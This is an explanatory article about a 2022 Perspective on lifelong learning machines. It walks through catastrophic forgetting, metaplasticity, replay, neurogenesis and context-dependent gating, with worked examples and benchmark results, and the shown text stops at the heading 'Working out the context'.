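# "Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines": the 2022 article on what machine learning can take from biology

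## What the article is and what it asks of a learning machine

*Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, by Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, is an article on what machine learning can take from the way animals learn. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it online on 23 March 2022. Lifelong learning, which many researchers call continual learning, is a system's ability to keep learning throughout its working life without losing old skills or needing ever more memory, computing power or energy. Species from invertebrates to humans have this ability. Kudithipudi and colleagues judged that machines mostly lacked it in 2022, and they argue that engineers can get closer to it by identifying the mechanisms that organisms use and building models of them.

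The article is a Perspective, a format journals use for argued overviews of a field. SpringerOpen, an imprint of the article's publisher, says Perspectives at one of its journals are for scientists to present a personal viewpoint, and asks authors to leave out original research. In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance and account for every study they find. Kudithipudi and colleagues describe no such procedure for choosing the works they discuss. Francisco Valero-Cuevas, a co-author and biomedical engineer, said in a news item from USC Viterbi, his engineering school, that the aim was to create a go-to resource for AI researchers for decades to come.

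The article's 43 authors worked at 25 institutions, and Dhireesha Kudithipudi, the first author, says they came from neuroscience, biology, machine learning, and electrical and computer engineering. The journal received their manuscript on 8 June 2021 and accepted it on 20 January 2022. Part of the funding came from Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), L2M was planned to last four years and have two strands. One would build systems that learn while in use and stay within preset limits, and the other would study how living things learn and whether machines could use the same principles. Hava Siegelmann, the last author listed, was L2M's programme manager, and a medal citation quoted by her university, UMass Amherst, credits her with having "created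 and managed" it. Ted Senator was programme manager by October 2021, and the article's acknowledgements credit Senator with the idea of writing a review.

The people making the article's argument were already committed to it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Seven of the article's authors presented their own L2M projects at a workshop that month, according to the agenda in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), and many of the models the article surveys are the authors' own work. The sponsor had also started from the view that biology had something to offer machines. Siegelmann said in the 2017 announcement that there were "almost certainly some secrets there".

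### How a network learns and forgets

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. To train the network, an engineer feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change:

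w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. After many thousands of such steps, the outputs are mostly right. The weights then hold everything the network has learned, and different skills share the same weights.

Suppose the engineer trains the network on task A and then on task B. While the network trains on B, L measures only errors on B, so the rule adjusts any weight that matters to both tasks to reduce those errors, regardless of the effect on A.

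A network with just two weights can lose one skill by learning another. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at 0. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and training moves both weights to 1. Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0), and training moves w₁ back to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now solves B, but its output on task A has dropped from 2 to 1. This happened because it was trained on the tasks one after the other. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would solve both, and training that alternates between A and B moves steadily towards those values.

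Networks of realistic size behave the same way, and the loss is severe. *Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2020), which also proposes a remedy, describes a network trained for 50 passes through MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then for 50 passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. After the first stage, the network recognised 97% of the test digits. In the second stage, it reached 85% accuracy on clothing, but within 25 passes its accuracy on digits fell to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

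Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), it came as something of a surprise. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had supposed that the many small weight changes for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they did not, even after little training on the new material. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget so much less. The obvious remedy, training on old and new examples together, works but requires a lot of computing. Even so, according to the 2024 chapter, companies tended to retrain whole networks from scratch at intervals.

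Freezing the network's weights would also stop the forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing new. This conflict between protecting old knowledge and learning new things is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. An average score can hide whether a system forgets old tasks or fails to learn new ones. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe two networks that both average 50% across two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, while the other is rigid and scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

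### Two ways to set the test

How hard it is for a network to avoid forgetting depends on what information it is given when tested. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, who also co-wrote the 2022 article, illustrate this in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020) with a network that first learns to tell cats from dogs and later learns to tell cows from horses.

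In task-incremental learning, the examiner tells the network which of the two lessons a picture belongs to, so the network only has to choose between cat and dog, or between cow and horse. In class-incremental learning, the examiner doesn't say which lesson it is, and the network must choose among all four animals. Chance accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, and the task is also harder because the network has never seen a cat and a cow in the same lesson, so no training step has pushed it to separate them. In effect, it has to work out which lesson the picture came from as well as which animal it shows.

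Success in the easier setting can mean little, because the machine always knows which task it faces. As van de Ven and colleagues point out in the 2024 chapter, an engineer can then give it a separate network for each task, and it forgets nothing. The challenge in this setting is to improve on that crude solution by using what the tasks have in common. The chapter also describes an intermediate setting, domain-incremental learning, in which the question stays the same while the conditions change, as when a driver encounters new weather.

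### The six features

Kudithipudi and colleagues list six features that a lifelong learning machine should have, only one of which is remembering. They illustrate these features with a robotic arm that learns to pack objects into boxes.

*Transfer and adaptation* is the ability to reuse knowledge to perform better and to adjust rapidly to new surroundings without offline retraining. Once the arm has learned to pack certain objects, it soon handles objects and boxes of other sizes and shapes. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting* is the ability to keep old skills while learning new ones. If the arm had learned another job before packing, it still does that job well after learning to pack.

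*Exploiting task similarity* means learning several tasks so that they help one another. Help can run forwards, when an old skill makes a new task easier, or backwards, when practice on the new task improves the old one. One way to get both is compositionality, which means splitting a task into parts that other tasks can use. Packing, for example, splits into positioning, gripping and translation (moving the object across). For a different task, the arm can reuse the positioning movement unchanged, but the gripping and translation are less useful.

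Task similarity overlaps with transfer and adaptation, since both definitions cover the use of old skills on new tasks. The robot example suggests a workable division, in which transfer and adaptation covers new variants of a job and task similarity covers parts common to different jobs. Two years later, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi made the list clearer by calling the first feature "adaptation" and putting all transfer between tasks under task similarity.

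*Task-agnostic learning* means that nobody tells the machine when its training switches from one task to another, or which of its skills a situation calls for. The robot arm has to detect for itself that it now needs the gripping it learned while packing. Class-incremental tests cover part of this, because the machine is not told which task it faces during testing. In many of these tests, though, it is still told during training when the task changes, which a robot at work could not count on.

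*Noise tolerance* is the ability to handle data that differ from the training data because the environment varies or the machine's own sensors do. For example, the arm was trained on a clear bench but now packs among irrelevant objects and distracting movement. Unlike adaptation, which would have the arm change its movement for a bigger box, noise tolerance means keeping the same movement despite the clutter.

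*Resource efficiency and sustainability* constrains everything else the machine does. An arm that stored every experience would need more storage each year. Kudithipudi and colleagues also require that learning not slow the machine's responses, and that the machine react as fast with many skills as with few.

Achieving one of the features can undermine another, which is why the article calls for all six together. Using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, but someone must identify the task, the networks share nothing, and every new task adds another network. Keeping all past data and retraining on it protects old skills but exceeds the limit on resources. Making weights harder to change also preserves old skills, but it can leave the machine slow to adapt.

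Results from L2M show that a system can do well on one feature and badly on another. At the DARPA workshop of October 2021, HRL Laboratories, a research company, presented a system with eleven learning components that drove simulated cars and motorcycles by day and night, in rain and in clear weather. When its tasks came in a widely mixed order, the system scored 10.74 on forward transfer, where anything above 1 was good, so its past experience helped greatly with new tasks. But it was still forgetting old tasks, and scored −2.09 on maintaining its performance on them, where the target was a score above 0.

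In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) evaluated the five systems that came out of L2M, using three conditions instead of six: continuous learning, transfer and adaptation, and scalability. They treat noise as part of continuous learning and have no separate condition for task-agnostic learning. Kudithipudi co-authored both papers, so the list of six is best read as one convenient way to divide the problem.

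### Nine mechanisms and two tables

Kudithipudi and colleagues relate the six features to nine biological mechanisms. The first four are neurogenesis (the birth of new neurons), episodic replay (the repetition of earlier brain activity during sleep or rest), metaplasticity (change in how easily a connection between neurons can change) and neuromodulation (control of activity and learning across many neurons by chemicals such as dopamine). The other five are context-dependent perception and gating (switching on only the neurons that suit the situation), hierarchical distributed systems (control spread over many local networks in the body), cognition outside the brain (learning by cells and tissues that have no neurons), reconfigurable organisms (bodies that keep working after drastic rearrangement) and multisensory integration (combining several senses).

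Two tables relate these mechanisms to the features, with the nine mechanisms as rows and the six features as columns. In the biology table, a coloured dot means that scientists think the mechanism contributes to that feature in living things, though it may not be enough on its own. In the machine table, each cell lists published works that use the mechanism to obtain the feature, and hatching marks the cells that have none. For instance, the network of Laborieux and colleagues belongs in the cell for metaplasticity and catastrophic forgetting. A side panel sorts the models by the tasks they were tested on, from image recognition to robotics.

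The article describes the biology by mechanism and the models by feature, so the same mechanism can appear in several places. Neuromodulation, for example, appears under adaptation, forgetting and noise tolerance. The cells in the table on machines contain reference numbers but no scores. A filled cell means that somebody built such a model and reported some benefit on a test they chose themselves. The tests used for two models in the same column may differ as much as the two with the cats and cows, and only the original papers show which tests were used.

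## Keeping old knowledge: metaplasticity and replay

Brains seem to protect old memories in at least two ways. Synapses, the connections between neurons, can become harder to change, and groups of neurons can repeat old activity between periods of new learning. Engineers have built versions of both, and how well they work depends heavily on the test.

### Synapses that become harder to change

A weight in an ordinary neural network is often a 32-bit number, which can take billions of values. Kudithipudi and colleagues put the lasting precision of a biological synapse at four or five bits at most, enough for 16 to 32 different strengths. With so few values available, new memories quickly overwrite old ones.

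In the solution they describe, several chemical processes inside the synapse run at different speeds. The fast ones register a new experience at once. The slow ones delay making the change permanent, so a stray signal leaves only a temporary trace, while a strong, recurring signal leaves a lasting one. The article lists this mechanism as metaplasticity.

Stefano Fusi, a co-author of the article, had helped to work out the theory years earlier. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, began by calculating how badly simple synapses perform. Suppose each of N synapses is a switch with two settings, weak and strong. Events that could flip a switch arrive at a rate r, and each succeeds with probability q. Storing a memory changes about qN switches, and later events gradually overwrite them. After a time t, the remaining trace has a size of about

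qN · e^(−qrt)

The same random flipping produces background noise of about √N. The memory is lost once its trace has shrunk to the level of the noise, which happens at about

t_max = ln(q√N) / (qr)

Because of the logarithm, adding synapses hardly extends how long a memory lasts. With one event every five seconds and q = 1, a million synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion hold it for about a minute. Synapses that switch less readily, with a smaller q, keep memories longer but record them more faintly. At the best value of q, a million synapses hold a memory for about half an hour, but even a fresh memory is less than three times as strong as the noise.

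The cascade model gets around this by letting each synapse change easily at some times and resist change at others. A synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has several levels, for example ten. The level doesn't affect the strength, only how easily the synapse flips to the other one. At the top level, an event that pushes toward the opposite strength always flips the synapse. At the second level it does so half the time, at the third a quarter of the time, and so on.

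An event that calls for strengthening flips a weak synapse from the top of its ladder to the top of the strong ladder. A second such event can't make the synapse any stronger, so it moves it down to the second level. A third moves it down again with probability one half. At the third level, an event that calls for weakening has only a one in four chance of flipping the synapse. After any flip, the synapse lands at the top of the other ladder, where it is easy to change again.

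At any moment, a large population has synapses at every level. The loose ones record new memories strongly and the stiff ones hold on to old memories. The trace therefore fades as t^(−3/4), much more slowly than an exponential, and human forgetting follows a similar curve. By the same rough estimate as before, a million synapses now hold a memory for about 14 hours and a billion for almost 60 days. These figures leave out constant factors. The formula Fusi and colleagues fitted to their model includes them and gives a little over an hour for a million synapses with 15 levels each, still far longer than 30 seconds.

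Even this is a best case, because the calculation assumes that an observer can read every synapse directly and that the memories are unrelated. The basic version also assumes that synapses are strengthened as often as they are weakened. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, report that the cascade model has had only limited success in deep neural networks. They suspect that training breaks the assumptions, since the updates to a weight don't balance out and the things a network learns are related.

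### A stiffening rule for artificial networks

Laborieux and colleagues applied the idea to binarized neural networks, where every weight is either +1 or −1. Engineers use these networks to save memory and energy. During training, the computer keeps a hidden number W for each weight and adjusts it in small steps, but the network uses only its sign. If W is already positive, raising it further doesn't change the output, but W then has to fall further before the weight flips. This makes the weight harder to change, much like a synapse that has moved down its ladder.

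Their rule strengthens this effect. Whenever an update would push W towards zero, they multiply it by

1 − tanh²(m·W)

where m sets how quickly weights stiffen. With m = 1.35, the value they used, the factor is 1 at W = 0, about 0.24 at W = 1 and about 0.018 at W = 2. An update that would normally move W by 0.1 towards zero therefore moves it by 0.024 from W = 1 and by only about 0.002 from W = 2. Updates away from zero keep their full size.

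The rule works because the size of the hidden value W reflects how much the weight matters. The loss in a binarized network depends only on the sign of W, so training keeps pushing the hidden value of a useful weight in the same direction, while that of an unimportant weight stays around zero. Laborieux and colleagues checked this by flipping weights in a network that had learned MNIST digits. The loss rose more when the flipped weights had larger hidden values. In an ordinary network, a useful weight instead settles at its best value. When they applied the rule to an ordinary network of the same layout, the network kept no more than three tasks above 90% accuracy.

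Their main test was permuted MNIST, in which each task applies a different fixed scramble to the pixels of all the digit images. After six tasks, the network with the stiffening rule scored 96.9% on the first task, against 9.2% for a network with no protection. It also scored 97.3% on the sixth task, so it could still learn new tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an established method, scored 96.8% on the first task. Cutting the learning rate tenfold after each task, a much cruder way to slow forgetting, gave 71.1%.

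The test was easier than it looks because someone had to specify the task so that the network could use the right normalization settings. These settings rescale the activity in the network's layers, and each task had its own. Laborieux and colleagues removed this help in another experiment, where they split Fashion-MNIST into 60 portions of 1,000 pictures and never reused a portion after training on it. The network did as well as an unprotected binarized network trained on the whole set. However, every portion contained all ten types of clothing, so the network never had to add a new class.

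EWC and a similar method, synaptic intelligence (SI), are regularization methods, which the article groups with metaplasticity. After task A, EWC records the value w* of each weight and an estimate F of its importance. It then trains the network on task B with a modified loss:

L = L_B + (λ/2) · Σ F · (w − w*)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how strongly the method protects them. F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to a small change in a weight. SI uses a similar penalty but estimates importance during training, by adding up how much changes to each weight lowered the loss.

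The two-weight network from the previous section shows a weakness of such penalties. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 2, but the penalty protects the old value of each weight separately. After task A, both weights are 1 and equally important. Task B requires w₁ to be 0, while the penalty pulls it back towards 1, so it stops somewhere in between and the network gets both tasks partly wrong. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would solve both tasks, but nothing moves w₂ because its input in task B is 0.

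Stiffening weights also uses up a network's capacity. When Laborieux and colleagues trained their network on ten tasks, it kept its accuracy on the first ones but did worse on the last, because too few weights could still change easily. EWC made better use of small networks in this test. Kudithipudi and colleagues accept that a method with fixed capacity can't learn an endless series of tasks, and they suggest that some controlled growth may be desirable.

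The alternative is to let old knowledge fade. Laborieux and colleagues also tried a more complicated rule in which each weight has several hidden values that change at different speeds. With that rule, the network did best on the newest task and slowly forgot the oldest. Zenke and Laborieux regard gradual forgetting as healthy in a memory of limited size because it makes room for new memories. The better choice depends on the machine's job. A robot that must never lose a safety routine needs to protect old knowledge, while one whose surroundings keep changing may be better off letting it fade.

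### Replay in the brain

As a rat moves through different places, cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories of events, fire one after another. When the rat later sleeps or rests, the same cells fire again in the same order, often in bursts that compress several seconds of movement into a fraction of a second. Bruce McNaughton, who later co-wrote the article, and Matthew Wilson reported such reactivation in 1994. Researchers later observed this replay in the hippocampus and the cortex at the same time.

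According to an influential theory, the hippocampus learns quickly, then gradually teaches the slower-learning cortex through replay during sleep. The cortex mixes this new material with replay of its own older patterns, so new learning doesn't overwrite them. Alternating between tasks A and B would prevent forgetting in the two-weight network in the same way.

There is good evidence that replay helps to form memories. In one experiment that Kudithipudi and colleagues cite, suppressing the bursts that accompany replay impaired spatial memory. The evidence that replay prevents catastrophic forgetting in brains is much weaker. Barry and Love (2022), in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, noted that empirical support for this idea had not yet appeared. The theory also doesn't cover everything that animals learn. People can learn some motor skills without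 losing old ones, even though these skills probably don't depend on the hippocampus.

Replay doesn't always reproduce past experience accurately either. In 2019 Stella and colleagues reported hippocampal activity that traced random paths instead of routes the animal had taken. Kudithipudi and colleagues suggest that this may resemble generative replay, in which a machine practises on examples it generates from a learned model, so it doesn't need to store the originals. The comparison is plausible, but random paths don't show that the brain uses invented experiences to protect old memories. According to Barry and Love, nobody had yet found generative replay of categories in the human brain.

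### Replay of generated examples

In their 2020 work, van de Ven and colleagues first tested a standard form of generative replay. It uses a main network that classifies pictures and a generator network that learns to produce similar ones. When a new task begins, the old generator produces pictures and the old main network labels them. Both networks then train on a mixture of these and the new pictures. The generator relies on its own earlier output to avoid forgetting how to draw the old classes.

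In tests on split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, every method prevented forgetting in the task-incremental setting, where the network only has to choose between two digits. In the class-incremental setting, where it has to choose among all the digits seen so far, EWC and SI failed and only generative replay worked.

*Three types of incremental learning* (2022) gives exact scores from a later comparison of these and other methods. It also covers CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, which the researchers split into ten tasks. The scores are average accuracies in per cent after the last task.

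| Method | Digits, task-incremental | Digits, class-incremental | Photographs, task-incremental | Photographs, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 8.1 |
| Standard generative replay | 99.5 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.6 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 25.8 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
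| Training on all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

On the class-incremental digit test, EWC and SI did little better than a network that recognises only the last two digits it learned, which would score about 20%. As with the cats and cows, the network never trains on 1s and 2s together, and protecting old weights can't make up for that. Replay helps because it mixes generated 1s with real 2s during training.

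Replaying everything learned so far takes longer with each new task. Van de Ven and colleagues avoided this by replaying a fixed number of pictures at each training step and dividing them among the old tasks. They started with 128 replayed pictures for every 128 new ones and then cut the number. In the class-incremental setting, replaying even one picture per 128 new ones worked better than every method without replay. Accuracy fell only moderately when a very small generator produced poor pictures of digits.

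They think so little replay is enough because remembering something is much easier than learning it. To test this, they reset the network's weights before each task, so it had to relearn all the old digits from replay. Replaying only a few pictures, or poor ones, was then no longer enough.

Photographs were much harder. On CIFAR-100, the generated pictures were too poor to stand in for the old classes, and standard generative replay did not prevent severe forgetting. A better generator might have helped, but such generators take a lot of computation to run and are themselves hard to train one task at a time.

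Van de Ven and colleagues instead made four changes based on the brain. The most important was to generate the activity of a layer inside the network instead of pixels, because people don't replay memories all the way back to the retina. This activity is also simpler than a picture. They built the generator into the main network as feedback connections, because the hippocampus sits at the top of the cortex's processing hierarchy. The third change let the network control which class it replays, and the fourth switched off a different random set of the generator's units for each class. A fifth change, from machine learning, gives each generated example a probability for every class instead of a single label, so an ambiguous example does less harm.

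With these changes, replay worked on photographs, though not well. Brain-inspired replay scored 25.8% in the later class-incremental comparison. In the 2020 experiments, van de Ven and colleagues combined it with SI and reached 34.4%. SI alone is almost useless on this test, so the gain suggests that protecting weights and replaying examples help in different ways. The same combination averaged 90.4% on 100 permuted-MNIST tasks, whereas standard generative replay began to fail after about 15.

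A network that replays generated inner activity must keep its early layers nearly unchanged, or the replayed activity no longer matches what those layers produce. Before testing on CIFAR-100, Van de Ven and colleagues therefore trained the early layers on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, and then froze them. Every method they compared had this advantage, but frozen layers probably make it harder to learn very different images.

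Barry and Love found further support for replaying inner activity. They taught ten new categories of photographs to a larger network that already knew 1,000, and added generated replay between rounds of training. Replay from a late layer improved recognition of new photographs most, and replay from the earliest layer least. The experiment shows that replay can help a network generalise, but it provides little evidence about forgetting because the network learned all ten categories together.

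Storing old photographs worked better than brain-inspired replay in the class-incremental comparison. It scored 37.6%, but the network had to keep 100 of the 500 training images in each class, which may be impossible when memory is limited or the images are private. The best method that stored no images scored 46.8%, higher than both, and didn't use replay. It learned a separate generative model for each class and assigned each new photograph to the class whose model fitted it best.

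The task-incremental results also look less impressive compared with a simple alternative. Dividing the available weights into a separate small network for each task gave 76.8% on the photographs, slightly more than EWC or SI. Brain-inspired replay reached 79.1%.

Storing real examples doesn't remove the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Improvements to dark experience replay and reservoir sampling* examines a method that stores old examples together with the network's earlier outputs for them. In task-incremental tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with room for 5,120 stored examples, the original method preserved old knowledge so strongly that the network learned new tasks poorly. With a rival method, the network learned quickly at first but forgot too much. Two modified versions balanced retention and learning better and were more accurate than either method.

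### A sleep phase without old examples

Maxim Bazhenov, another co-author of the article, and his group took the comparison with sleep further by adding a sleep phase after each task (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022, *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*). During this phase, the network's units are either on or off, like neurons that fire or stay silent. The input is random noise in which pixels that were brighter on average in past training light up more often.

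A simple local rule then changes the weights. If one unit and the next both switch on, the connection between them gets stronger. If only the second switches on, the connection gets weaker. This process uses no old pictures or correct answers, and the network only has to store the average brightness of each pixel from past tasks.

In class-incremental tests, sleep raised accuracy from 19.5% to 48.5% on MNIST and from 19.0% to 44.6% on CIFAR-10. EWC scored 20.4% on MNIST and 18.5% on CIFAR-10. Since the sleep phase used no old examples, some of the apparently forgotten knowledge must still have been in the weights. A very small network showed how sleep could recover it. Training on new pictures had made old ones trigger the new answers, and sleep weakened the connections responsible.

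The recovery can weaken new learning. Tadros and colleagues split CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, into two tasks. Without sleep, the network scored about 5% on the first task and 95% on the second. With sleep, it scored 63% on the first but only 45% on the second.

Orthogonal weight modification is a regularization method that allows only weight changes that don't alter the network's responses to old inputs. In the two-weight example, it would lower w₁ and raise w₂ by the same amount until they reached 0 and 2. It scored 77.0% on MNIST, well above sleep, but only 34.2% on CIFAR-10. So not every method that restricts weight changes fails on class-incremental tests the way EWC and SI do.

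Sleep helped more when combined with stored examples. A network that kept 0.75% of its old data scored 79.9% on MNIST and 39.4% on CIFAR-10, and adding sleep raised these scores to 86.5% and 58.2%. Each sleep phase took about as much computation as training on one more task.

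## Making room and choosing when to learn: neurogenesis, gating and neuromodulation

A network that protects old knowledge by making its weights harder to change eventually runs out of flexible ones. The article describes three other mechanisms that offer ways to avoid this. Neurogenesis adds neurons, gating uses different neurons in different situations, and neuromodulation controls how much neurons learn from an experience.

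### New neurons in animals and people

Kudithipudi and colleagues say that adult brains produce neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and in the subventricular zone, beside the brain's fluid-filled cavities. In mice, new cells from the subventricular zone migrate to the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells. Adult mice make new neurons faster when they have richer experiences. Kudithipudi and colleagues take this as a sign that brains adjust the supply of new neurons to how much there is to learn, so that new memories can use new cells and leave the old ones alone. That is a reasonable guess, but a higher birth rate doesn't show that the new cells protect old memories.

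They also write that adult neurogenesis "is known to occur" in both places. The study they cite for the dentate gyrus used rats, and researchers still disagreed about whether neurogenesis happens in adult humans when they wrote. In 2018 a team that included Shawn Sorrells and Arturo Alvarez-Buylla examined 59 human brain samples, from fetuses to people aged 77. Scientific American reported that the team had expected many young neurons in the hippocampus but couldn't find them in adults. The same year, Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported abundant young neurons in older adults.

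Part of the difference may come from how the two teams treated the tissue. According to *Do new neurons grow in the adult human hippocampus?*, a review of the evidence, young neurons can be hard to detect if too much time passes after death or the tissue spends too long in preservative. The choice of chemical markers also matters. In a 2018 exchange of letters (Buchtel, Sorrells and colleagues), Sorrells's side disputed Boldrini's interpretation of the cells. Scientific American's *‘Super agers’ with great memory have more young brain cells* explains that mice are easier to study because researchers can inject them with chemicals that trace a neuron from birth, which they can't do in living people.

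Researchers later turned to sequencing to see which genes were active in each cell. *Survey of transcriptome analyses of hippocampal neurogenesis* reports that when standard software sorted the cells in three datasets, no distinct group of young neurons appeared. But another team trained an algorithm on known examples and found young neurons at every age.

The evidence for adult neurogenesis has strengthened since the article came out. *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025) reports dividing cells of the kind that produce neurons. The researchers trained an algorithm on cells from six children aged five or younger, then used it to find similar cells in nine people aged 20 to 78, according to The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains*. In 2026, Disouky and colleagues analysed more than 355,000 cell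 nuclei and also concluded that adults make new neurons and that the process declines in Alzheimer's disease, as a student journal at Bowdoin College reported. In August 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced in *Depression Stalls Formation of New Brain Cells* that neurogenesis stalls in adults with major depression. Maura Dupont, who led that work, published the 2018 study under the name Boldrini.

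Some researchers now consider it settled that adult humans make new neurons. National Geographic reported that Sorrells remains sceptical because all the evidence is indirect, and finding a cell that resembles a child's progenitor cell is not the same as observing a new neuron form. Eva Feldman, a neurologist, told the magazine that the debate had moved on to how many neurons adults make and what those neurons do. Older people with exceptional memories have more young neurons, but Feldman pointed out that this is only an association. Engineers can copy neurogenesis from rodents either way, but it is much less certain that new neurons are the reason people can keep learning throughout life.

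### A network that grows

Draelos, Miner and colleagues (2016), in *Neurogenesis Deep Learning*, developed a rule for when an artificial network should add units. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Theirs passed the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit through layers of 200, 100 and 75 units to reduce them to 20 numbers. They first trained it only on 1s and 7s, then introduced the other eight digits one at a time.

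A network that knows only 1s and 7s redraws a 4 badly because it has no units for some of the shapes. The squared difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error, therefore measures novelty. Layer by layer, the algorithm counts how many pictures of the new digit have an error above a threshold, which the engineer bases on the errors for digits already learned. If too many pictures exceed it, the algorithm adds units, trains them on those pictures and counts again.

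Suppose the engineer tolerates 50 badly drawn pictures, and 300 of the 4s are above the threshold. A first batch of new units might reduce the count to 120 and a second to 40, so the layer stops growing. The engineer also caps the number of units each layer can gain.

While the new units learn, the weights leading into the old ones stay frozen. The weights that turn the old units' activity back into a picture change at a hundredth of the normal rate. The whole layer then trains at this slow rate on the new digit mixed with generated examples of the old ones. For each digit, the network stores the average activity of its middle layer and a record of how it varies. It creates the examples by drawing random values that fit these statistics and decoding them into pictures.

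Growth without this replay did not improve the drawings. With replay, the growing network did slightly better than a fixed network that started at the same final size and also used replay, so most of the improvement came from replay. The fixed network often redrew old digits as ones it had learned more recently, while the growing network kept them more stable. Draelos and colleagues measured how well the networks redrew digits, not how well they recognised them, so the results can't be compared with other methods' accuracies.

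In a second experiment, they started with all ten digits and added the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, this time replaying real examples. The growing network ended with a lower error than the fixed one on every character. It added most of its units early. M needed many new units, but by the time the network reached W, it already had the features to draw it.

This slowdown matters because larger networks need more memory and computation. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* calls growing networks unscalable, since they need ever more neurons as they learn. The number of connections grows even faster, because doubling the size of two neighbouring layers quadruples the weights between them. The letters show that growth can taper off when new material shares features with old material. However, 62 kinds of handwritten character are a favourable case, and the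 network of a robot that keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks might never stop growing. Kudithipudi and colleagues accept that growth needs limits. They suggest adding units only for material that is really new, and they mention a system for simulated mazes that also removes unneeded connections.

Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't correspond closely to the adult brain. It grows in layers that resemble the visual cortex, where adult mammals produce few new neurons, so it is more like a visual system that is still developing. They also suggest that a large network of fixed size might not need to grow if it kept some units in reserve.

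### A different set of units for each task

Context-dependent gating does something similar with a fixed network by switching on only some of its neurons in any one situation. Kudithipudi and colleagues say this reduces interference between similar experiences. Their main example is the olfactory bulb, which receives more input from the rest of the brain than from the nose, so an animal can respond differently to the same smell in different circumstances. They also say that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps store strategies for particular contexts. For example, someone who knows the sea can quickly fit a new beach into what they already know.

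Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, tested a simple version of gating on permuted MNIST, the test with scrambled digits, with 100 tasks in a row. Their network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 2,000 units each. For each task, they chose 80% of these units at random and multiplied their activity by zero. The same units stayed off whenever the network was trained or tested on that task.

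A weight can change only if the units at both of its ends are on. Each task uses 400 units in each hidden layer, 20% of the total, and two tasks share about 80 of them. A task can therefore use only 4% of the weights between hidden layers (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A second task uses only about 4% of the first task's weights there, so training on it leaves the rest of them unchanged.

Over 100 tasks, though, the overlaps accumulate. A weight between the hidden layers is used in four tasks on average, and a weight between a pixel and the first hidden layer in about 20. This explains why gating alone scored 97.1% after ten tasks but only 61.4% after 100. Masse and colleagues therefore combined it with EWC and SI, which protect important weights. The scores below are average accuracies over all 100 tasks.

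| Method | Needs to know the task? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 19.1 |
| Gating alone | Yes | 61.4 |
| EWC | No | 70.8 |
| SI | No | 82.3 |
| SI with a task signal | Yes | 89.6 |
| SI with a task signal and five separate subnetworks | Yes | 93.1 |
| SI with gating | Yes | 95.4 |

EWC with gating also scored 95.4%. Combining SI with gating works because SI protects the weights that tasks share, while gating leaves many weights free for later tasks. Gating cut the average importance that SI assigned to first-layer weights from 0.79 to 0.22. After 500 tasks, SI with gating still scored 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for SI alone.

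Comparing SI with and without gating overstates the benefit of gating, because only the gated network received information about which task it was performing. A task-identifying signal alone raised SI's score by 7.3 points. With gating, the score was another 5.8 points higher.

Gating also helped with photographs. Masse and colleagues divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into 100 tasks of ten classes and had all the tasks share ten output units. SI scored 12.3% alone, 42.7% with a task signal and 50.7% with gating. A network that was reset before each task, and so didn't have to retain earlier ones, averaged 56.5%. When the researchers gave each class its own output unit and switched off those that didn't belong to the current task, EWC reached 54.9% without gating of the hidden layers. Gating is therefore most useful when tasks have to share outputs.

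### Working out the context

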